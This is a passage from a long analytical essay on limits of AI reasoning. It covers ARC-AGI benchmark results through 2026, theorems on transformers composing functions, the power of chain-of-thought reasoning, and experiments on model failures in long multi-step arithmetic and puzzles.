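Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes trained neural networks as static databases that can look things up and blend them but have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". For several years, scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark fitted that description. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up their basic language models roughly 50,000-fold, and the models' score rose from 0% to about 10%. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from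 the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run a yearly contest on the benchmark.

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that the organisers mostly keep secret, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

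ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's contest, where programs have to run on limited hardware, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline.

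*ARC Prize 2025* reports that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 kept a puzzle if at least two members of the public had solved it, out of the two to ten who tried. The human benchmark of 100% is therefore a collective score, and a typical person working alone could miss quite a few puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaces grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. Success depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced this version, counts it as beaten when an AI matches human efficiency across all the private games.

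The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The scoring made them look slightly worse than they were because it squared the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that took 100 actions to finish a level, against a human benchmark of 10, got only 1% for that level. Still, the models were far behind humans. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

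OpenAI found that much of this gap came from the software around the model. The Decoder, a news site, explained that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company so that the comparison is fair.

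ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, and the adapted one uses each company's own method of preserving the model's reasoning.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% to 81% | 97.7% |
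| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

For Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, early reports gave 79% and Faisal gives 81.2%.

ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but a model overtook the human median in less than six months.

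### What produced the gains

Written reasoning made the largest difference on the first version. A basic language model in 2025 still scored around 10%, while o3 had passed 75% the year before. Both are transformers, and neither changes its weights while it works on a puzzle, but o3 could try an idea, write down what happened and try another. Chollet was therefore largely right that making the basic models bigger wasn't enough, but the solution was a new way of training and running the same architecture. This counts against premise (3), that neither a workaround nor a new architecture will supply the missing ability soon.

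*ARC Prize 2025* describes the method behind that year's progress as a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. The report found that the loop works when the model already has the relevant background knowledge and gets a clear signal about whether its solution is right. Grid puzzles provide that signal automatically, since a proposed rule either reproduces the example outputs or doesn't. Plenty of skilled work lacks such a signal, as Ruthenis argued about reinforcement learning.

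Practice on similar puzzles also helped, though nobody has measured how much. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The rules allowed this, but the people o3 was compared with hadn't practised. *ARC Prize 2025* found that models used the benchmark's numbering of colours without being told about it, a sign that ARC puzzles had become common in training data. The Decoder reported that many models did significantly worse on puzzles that weren't public. Keeping test puzzles secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but they can still learn the tricks that puzzle designers like to use.

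Two small, narrow programs can solve some of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A network with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver that has no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which lends some support to Marcus's view that the two approaches work better together. Neither program could hold a conversation, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is poor evidence of general ability. Large models are a different case because they can also do many other things.

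Cost was the main objection to o3. *Deep Learning with Python* puts the two o3 results at about $200 and more than $20,000 per puzzle, and Chollet compared them to "cracking a code with a supercomputer". The objection was reasonable, but the 2019 formula measures efficiency relative to a system's knowledge and experience and has no term for computation. The objection has also weakened quickly, since contest entries that run on limited hardware now solve most of the harder second set. However, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that programs with similar accuracy could still differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. Running GPT-6 Astra on a full set of ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 depending on the settings, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted.

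A better objection is based on the 2019 definition, whose formula divides by experience. A model that has read much of the internet has had vastly more experience than any person. The ARC tests don't measure experience, but are designed to make it irrelevant by using unfamiliar tasks. Someone can therefore accept every score above and still hold that these models are unintelligent in Chollet's sense, because they needed so much training to achieve those scores. But an employer doesn't have to repeat that training for each new task, and so cares about what the models can do after it.

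The test setup mattered most on ARC-AGI-3. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at a low level of reasoning to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7% at every level. More reasoning evidently made up for some of the lost memory but added little when the memory was intact. The standard setup imposes something like the memory loss that Lunt wrongly attributed to transformers. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that loss. This is a fair demand on AGI, but the adapted score is more relevant to the plateau argument, because a company that uses an agent has no reason to delete its reasoning after every step.

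### What Chollet says now

Chollet's best-known criticism of language models is out of date. In 2024, before o3, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. At the time, he doubted that scaled-up language models would solve ARC. After o3, he accepted that it showed signs of real fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to handle problems one hasn't prepared for, and narrowed his criticism to pretraining. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His laboratory, Ndea, is pursuing a different design, which The Decoder compares to a programmer who builds a library of reusable code and assembles new programs from it.

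ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra's results, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

This isn't a clear case of sceptics changing their criteria after a model meets them, though they sometimes do. Before any model had solved the games in ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, one of its designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving them wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, and that the test could show only that AGI was still missing. ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows that. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just new combinations of known ones. Mathematicians may find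 out sooner whether AI can produce new ideas, because AI systems are already proving theorems that had been open for decades.

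## Theorems on composing functions

A theorem can rule out a task for every transformer of a given kind, however developers train it, while test scores only record what particular models did. Much of the talk of hard limits on composition goes back to *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024). They wanted to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and used the question about Chopin's father as an example.

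### One layer and two lists

A prompt might contain two lists of $n$ facts each and a question. One list gives each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), the other gives each mother's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question is "What is the profession of John's mother?" Peng and colleagues write $g$ for the relation applied first, "mother of", and $f$ for the second, "profession of", so the answer is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is John.

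A transformer layer usually runs several copies of attention side by side, called heads. Let $H$ be the number of heads, $d$ the length of the list of numbers that each head produces, and $p$ the number of bits in each number. According to the theorem, a single layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

The theorem also gives a minimum error rate. If the right side exceeds the left by $R$, the layer is wrong with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ on a random list and question.

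The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye has the table for $f$, Grace has the table for $g$, and Xavier has $x$. Faye and Grace may also know $x$, but they can only send messages to Xavier, who has to name $f(g(x))$. Grace may send as much as she likes, so she sends $g(x)$. Xavier now knows that John's mother is Helen, but he doesn't know anyone's profession. Faye knows all the professions, but she doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's, so she has to send her whole table.

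Specifying the whole table takes $n \log_2 n$ bits, because each of the $n$ entries could have any of $n$ values. With four entries there are $4^4 = 256$ possible tables, and Faye needs 8 bits to say which one she has. If she sends only 7 bits, she has 128 messages for 256 tables, so at least two tables must share a message. Those two tables list different professions for at least one person. If Xavier receives the shared message and needs that person's profession, he can't tell which of the two is correct.

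Attention has the same problem as Faye. At the position of the question, each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, and this average splits into parts according to whose tokens they are:

$$\text{output} = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

$F$ is the weighted sum of the values from Faye's list, and $F'$ is the sum of their weights. $G$ and $X$ are defined the same way for the other two. Each head therefore receives only $d+1$ numbers from Faye's list, $d$ in $F$ and one in $F'$, which comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits over all the heads. If a layer below the bound could always compose, Faye could send Xavier those numbers and he would learn the answer from fewer than $n \log_2 n$ bits, which is impossible. The layer can't always compose because it has to reduce the whole list of professions to a few numbers before it has identified the person whose profession is needed.

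For a layer the size of GPT-3's, with 96 heads, $d = 128$ and 16-bit numbers, the left side is

$$96 \times 129 \times 16 = 198{,}144 \text{ bits}$$

The right side reaches this value at about $n = 14{,}350$, where $\log_2 n$ is about 13.81. With shorter lists than that, the theorem implies nothing. At twice that length, $n = 28{,}700$, the right side is about 425,000 bits and the guaranteed error is

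$$\frac{425{,}000 - 198{,}000}{3 \times 425{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

The guaranteed error rate never rises above one third, however long the lists get. A real layer could make errors much more often, because the proof allows for the best possible encoding of Faye's list, and a weighted average is a crude encoding.

### Why a second layer is enough

Peng and colleagues point out that the proof barely uses $g$. The layer fails at looking up a value in $f$. They say the same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token.

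*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) helps explain when a lookup is hard. The prompt contains $n$ bits and a number $i$, and the network has to output the $i$-th bit. One small layer can do this if $i$ comes last and the network answers at that position. If $i$ comes first and the network answers at a separate end token, one small layer isn't enough, but two are. So one small layer can look up an item when the answering position already holds its index, but not when that position still has to find the index.

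Composition is a case of the second kind. The position that holds "John" doesn't yet hold "Helen", but one layer can fetch "Helen" and the next can look up her profession. In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) confirm that two layers can compose two functions. They also proved that a small one-layer transformer fails on long enough lists even if it calculates with infinitely many digits, whereas Peng and colleagues' bound weakens as the precision $p$ grows.

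The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of hallucinations. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers have the same weakness, and they collected examples of commercial models making mistakes when composing functions. But those models had many layers, and the examples involved far fewer than 14,350 items, so the bound doesn't explain the mistakes.

### Deeper transformers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, then proved a limit for the harder case of any fixed number of layers, $L$. In their task, the network applies $L$ functions in sequence, and each function takes the previous result and another item from the question. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order. In a model that writes text, a position can't use later positions, so the network has to process the last function without any information about which entry it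 will need.

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, $L$ layers can't solve this task if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

This result is important as theory because it was the first of its kind for more than one layer that didn't rest on an unproven conjecture, but it puts almost no limit on real models. With two layers the exponent is $2^{-8}$, or 1/256, and a prompt length of a million tokens raised to that power is about 1.06. At that length, the theorem covers only transformers with $Hdp$ of about 1, such as a single head that produces a single one-bit number. For the GPT-3-sized layer above, $Hdp$ is about 197,000. For the theorem to cover two such layers, the prompt would have to be about $10^{1355}$ tokens long, and every additional layer makes the required length vastly greater. The real limit may well set in at shorter prompts than the proof can show, but nobody has shown where.

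Chen and colleagues also describe three easy ways to solve the task. With one extra layer, the network's size needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of $n$. A transformer whose positions can attend in both directions needs only about $\log L$ layers. A single layer can do it with $L$ steps of chain of thought, because each written result becomes the input to the next lookup. One layer can therefore easily compose a hundred functions by writing down a hundred results, while a hundred layers might fail if they had to produce the answer without intermediate steps.

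Quanta Magazine presented this work as evidence of a "hard limit" and concluded that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models. That conclusion is fair for a model with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately. But Peng's comment to Quanta was milder. Peng said that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the problems become hard again if they grow too. Large enough problems are also beyond a laptop with a fixed amount of memory.

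One kind of composition might stay hard for transformers even with more layers. To answer whether John knows anyone who knows Mary, for example, the network may have to check hundreds of John's acquaintances instead of following a single link. Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) found no way for a small transformer to do this with any fixed number of layers, and conjectured that none exists. But every impossibility theorem in their paper covers only one layer, as *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out.

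### Limits that depend on conjectures

Older work covers deeper networks by simplifying them or by relying on an unproved assumption. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with "hard" attention, in which each position takes information only from its best match, can't recognise parity or check that brackets balance, but real transformers use weighted averages. Peng and colleagues note that Hahn's limits seem to matter only for unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers built transformers that handle both tasks at every practical length.

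*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by reasonably small circuits of fixed depth. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, each doing many simple calculations at once, so a circuit of fixed depth can imitate it. The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

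It is well established that a transformer's forward pass falls within TC⁰. Proving that a given problem lies outside TC⁰ is much harder, and in June *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described this as a central open problem. Claims that a forward pass can't solve a problem because it lies outside TC⁰ therefore usually rely on a conjecture. If precision stays fixed however long the prompt gets, however, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that a forward pass falls into a weaker class called AC⁰, and theorists proved decades ago that parity is outside AC⁰.

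Peng and colleagues rely on a conjecture called L ≠ NL. An ordinary program can carry out a transformer's forward pass with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, if it recalculates intermediate results whenever it needs them. According to the conjecture, that much memory isn't enough for certain search problems, such as deciding whether any sequence of steps from a given list leads from a starting point to a goal. If the conjecture is true, no transformer can solve this problem for all prompts in one forward pass. Peng and colleagues call results like this "mere warnings", since they apply only beyond some unknown size. They add that the difficulty begins only when the chain of steps is longer than the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 20 for a million tokens.

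They also used this theorem to explain why language models do badly at long multiplication and logic puzzles, but the explanation doesn't work for multiplication. Circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if they have gates that take majority votes, so multiplication is inside TC⁰. Peng and colleagues proved that it is hard to evaluate any circuit given as input, whereas multiplication needs only one particular circuit. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that fixed depth rules out. A network that can't multiply in one pass may instead have too few layers for the required circuit, or training may have failed to find it.

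Widely used conjectures can also turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. A refutation removes the premise of every theorem that assumed the hypothesis, but this one would change nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorems about transformers rest on other conjectures, but those might also be false, and even if they are true, the limits might appear only at sizes nobody will ever meet.

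### What written steps add and what they cost

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates. Roughly, each token is the output of one gate. Attention looks up the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, and a small network combines them. To find the parity of 1,000 bits, for example, the model can go through them one by one, writing whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, until the last answer covers all 1,000.

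Any program that runs in polynomial time unrolls into a circuit with polynomially many gates, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens has the power of polynomial-time computation, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. Li and colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that writing these tokens adds power at fixed precision. At the higher precision of the TC⁰ results, they had to assume that some problems with small circuits are outside TC⁰. They also trained networks to combine several rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing.

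The chain usually has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that many sequential tasks probably need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. For repeated composition, Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}$$

written steps when there are enough functions to apply. This bound is very loose. With the constants in their proof and a layer the size of GPT-3's, it means nothing until $n$ reaches about two billion.

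Sharper results exist for hard attention. *Indexing* cites a proof by Barceló and colleagues that a single layer of any size needs exactly $k$ written steps to compose $k$ functions. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum lengths for several other algorithmic problems and showed that these are close to the best possible. Composing functions therefore takes about one written result per function. Peng and colleagues mention the genealogy that opens Matthew's gospel, which has about 40 links from father to son. Tracing all of it means writing about 40 names, which a current model can do in seconds.

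He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether models depend on what they write. In one task, an object has 60 possible orientations, and the network has to apply a series of rotations and name the object's final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting the rotations of each kind isn't enough. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

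Without a chain, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. So, at least on this task, a network can do more sequential steps in one forward pass than it has layers, but the number is still limited. Networks that recorded only every second rotation, or fewer, did no better than chance.

He and colleagues also proved that if a task needs serial work, no training method can compress the reasoning into a fixed number of tokens. Filler tokens don't help, because they let the network do more steps in parallel, but not more in sequence. They use TC⁰ as the limit on a forward pass in their proofs, so the claim that the rotation task is serial still depends on a conjecture about TC⁰.

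Larger models also relied on their chains. On two sets of contest mathematics problems, erasing what open-weight reasoning models had written lowered their scores by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in the chain barely lowered scores, because the chain already contained the answer. But a chain didn't guarantee success. Even when Alibaba's Qwen3-32B could finish its reasoning, it got 62% on the rotation task with four rotations and only 29% with eight.

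### Learning the steps and changing attention

Training doesn't always find the solutions that these theorems allow. He and colleagues tested networks on a variant of the rotation task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so a network should be able to solve it without a chain. On 128 steps their networks reached only 25%, because training hadn't found the circuit.

The experiments in *Indexing* give the theory more support. When the proofs allowed a small solution and the network received position information in a suitable form, training found the solution in all but two of 160 runs. The networks consistently failed, with as few as 64 bits, when the proofs ruled out a small solution. However, this task is much simpler than composition. There are also some proofs about learning itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) shows that,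 in a simplified setting, training finds a step-by-step method that carries over to longer problems.

Other researchers have changed attention instead. Ordinary attention compares two positions at a time, while the Strassen attention that Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares three. This lets a single layer of constant size compose two functions and answer the question about John and Mary. It also learned these tasks in experiments. The drawback is that its computation grows faster than the square of the prompt's length, although more slowly than the cube. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes a block that follows links one after another. It can compose $m$ functions with lists of only $4m + 7$ numbers, so composing ten functions takes lists of 47 numbers.

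A transformer can also run the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, which supplies the loops that Lunt thought were missing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports a proof that such a network can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. The limit found by Lunt and colleagues still applies if the number of rounds is fixed, so looping removes the need to write out intermediate steps but doesn't reduce the number of steps required.

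Designs meant to use less computation than attention also have limits. State-space models read a text in order and keep a summary of fixed size. *Indexing* proves that no fixed number of small layers of this kind can output the $i$-th bit when $i$ comes last, because the summary would have to contain every bit. An ordinary transformer needs only one layer. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) adds that a state-space model with a fixed number of layers must grow with the length of the lists to compose a few more functions than it has layers. Replacing the transformer therefore doesn't necessarily fix problems with composition.

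### What follows for each kind of system

If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work in a single forward pass. This matters to customers who want instant answers. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that answers in one pass and is meant for tasks such as sorting messages and extracting facts. Those tasks probably need little sequential work, so the limit doesn't affect them. The same model would be a bad choice for tracking a long series of changes to an account.

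A model with a chain of thought no longer has this limit. In theory, the only problems still out of reach are those that take ordinary computers too long as well. If the model can write as much as it needs, it can perform any computation a computer can. Quanta Magazine argued that written reasoning merely extends the models' ability to do more sophisticated pattern matching, but pattern matching of this kind includes all of those computations, so calling it pattern matching doesn't imply a limit. The practical difficulties are serious, but they concern cost and reliability. The chain has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can read at once, and the model has to get nearly every step right.

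The theorems give even less support to claims about deep learning in general. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the TC⁰ result to the high parallelism of transformers, which also makes them practical to train on a huge scale. They expect any equally parallel design to have similar restrictions. On this account, the limit comes from parallel computing and would also apply to an equally parallel rule-based system. Marcus's objection that networks do badly on cases unlike their training examples is about learning, so results about what a network can represent will not settle it.

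An agent can avoid the problem by writing a program. Given two lists of 28,700 facts, it can write a few lines of code that look up John's mother and then her profession without mistakes. Peng and colleagues themselves noted that other researchers had connected transformers to databases of linked facts, which they called "precisely the right tool for performing function composition".

A sceptic who wants to base a forecast about agents on these theorems would need to find a part of skilled work that has to happen inside one forward pass, exceeds what dozens of layers can do, and can't be written down or given to a program. None of the theorems provides an example. The sceptic can reply that the model still has to choose the steps, and that each choice comes out of a forward pass. This is a reasonable worry, because a problem may have a solution made of easy steps that the model never finds.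 But whether that happens depends on what models learn and how reliably they carry it out, which we can only judge by giving them long problems and seeing where they fail.

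## Failures on long multi-step problems

Proofs show that a transformer with a chain of thought can carry out a long procedure, but experiments are needed to measure how often a trained model does so without a mistake. Researchers have tested this mostly with arithmetic and puzzles, because they can make these problems longer without changing the rules, and a program can check every step.

### Multiplication, logic puzzles and lists

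Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave language models three kinds of problem. One was multiplication. Another was a logic puzzle in which the solver works out who lives in which house from clues such as "Arnold is in the third house". In the third, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. A standard method, called dynamic programming, starts at the right-hand end and finds the best total for longer and longer stretches of the list:

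$$\text{best}_i = \max(\text{best}_{i+1},\; a_i + \text{best}_{i+2},\; 0)$$

Here $a_i$ is the number at position $i$. The best totals for this list are 2, 5, 5, 7 and finally 8.

The researchers drew each solution as a computation graph, in which every node is a number or partial result and arrows run from a step's inputs to its output. For 7 × 49, one node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which splits into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Another holds 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. Larger problems have deeper and wider graphs, meaning longer chains of dependent steps and more partial results to keep track of at once.

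*Faith and fate*, Dziri's (2023) summary for the Allen Institute for AI, reports that accuracy on multi-step problems fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. Showing GPT-4 some worked solutions raised its three-digit score to 92%, but scores on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

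To test whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest being three digits by three and four digits by two. It became almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened with the logic puzzles and with the lists, where it was trained on up to five numbers and tested on six to ten. Training on worked solutions didn't help with larger problems. Continuing to train on multiplication long after the scores had levelled off didn't help either, and cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

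The researchers suspected that the models were matching pieces of memorised solutions instead of following a procedure. They counted how often each partial result in a model's answer, together with all the steps leading to it, appeared in the training data. In multiplication and the list task, these pieces appeared significantly more often when the final answer was right. Correct answers also often came from incorrect working. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training on worked solutions, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working.

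This is good evidence that the models relied partly on memory, although problems made of common pieces might also be easier for other reasons. Dziri and colleagues went further and argued that writing one token after another is a fundamental handicap that step-by-step working can't remove. Their experiments don't establish that, because GPT-3 learned by imitating solutions and had not yet been trained with rewards for correct answers to hard problems, as reasoning models now are.

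### How small errors add up

Even a model that knows the right procedure can slip. If each step fails independently with probability $e$, and a single failure ruins the answer, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$(1-e)^n$$

People usually associate this argument with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$) and 500 steps only about 0.7% of the time ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$). A small gain in reliability, from 99% to 99.9% per step, raises those chances to about 90% and 61%.

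Dziri and colleagues proved a version of this result, but it doesn't fit GPT-4's scores. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. GPT-4 got 59% of the three-digit problems right, so if every product had the same chance of error, it should have got about 39% of the four-digit problems right. It got 4%. Either the steps became less reliable as the problems grew, or GPT-4 wasn't following this procedure.

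The argument fits some later results better. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the list task with the algorithm written out in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. It fell the same way on Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

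But the formula leaves out checking. A model that rereads its work or runs a test can respond to an earlier mistake, so what happens at one step depends on what happened before, and a wrong step no longer has to ruin the answer. Suppose that correct work goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and that the model repairs faulty work with probability $r$. If $s_n$ is the chance that the work is correct after $n$ steps, then

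$$s_{n+1} = (1-e)\,s_n + r\,(1-s_n)$$

If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$ and corrects an existing mistake with probability $r$, the chance that its work is correct settles at $r/(r+e)$ over many steps. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, the work is correct about 91% of the time after either 500 or 5,000 steps. Dziri and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from almost the same equation because they took $r$ to be the chance of getting back to the right answer by luck, which is tiny. Deliberate checking can make $r$ much larger if the model can detect and undo the mistake.

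*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested error correction on Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or just over a million. The system called a model separately for each move, discarded answers that showed signs of error, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It made every move correctly.

Some arithmetic shows why voting is so powerful. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance that the wrong answer is first to lead by $k$ votes is

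$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^k} = \frac{1}{1+99^k}$$

With a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. However, voting only works if the attempts fail independently. If a model makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain position, asking it again won't help. Most skilled work also doesn't split, as Tower of Hanoi does, into single steps with a clear right answer.

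### School problems with new numbers

A model can also fail on a short problem if the wording changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. They also made some questions longer and gave others extra remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

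| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues, who mostly worked at Apple, suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new versions is weak evidence for this. Critics argued that they had used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop isn't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Gemma, a small open model from Google, was much less accurate on longer questions, but the added length made no clear difference to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

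The irrelevant remarks are better evidence. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such mistakes matter at work, where nobody removes the irrelevant details first. Still, the remarks lowered o1-preview's score by about 15 points and GPT-4o's by about 32, so the weakness varied a lot between models with the same basic architecture.

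### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size: Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times without tools, and a program checked every move.

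On easy puzzles, models that answered without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

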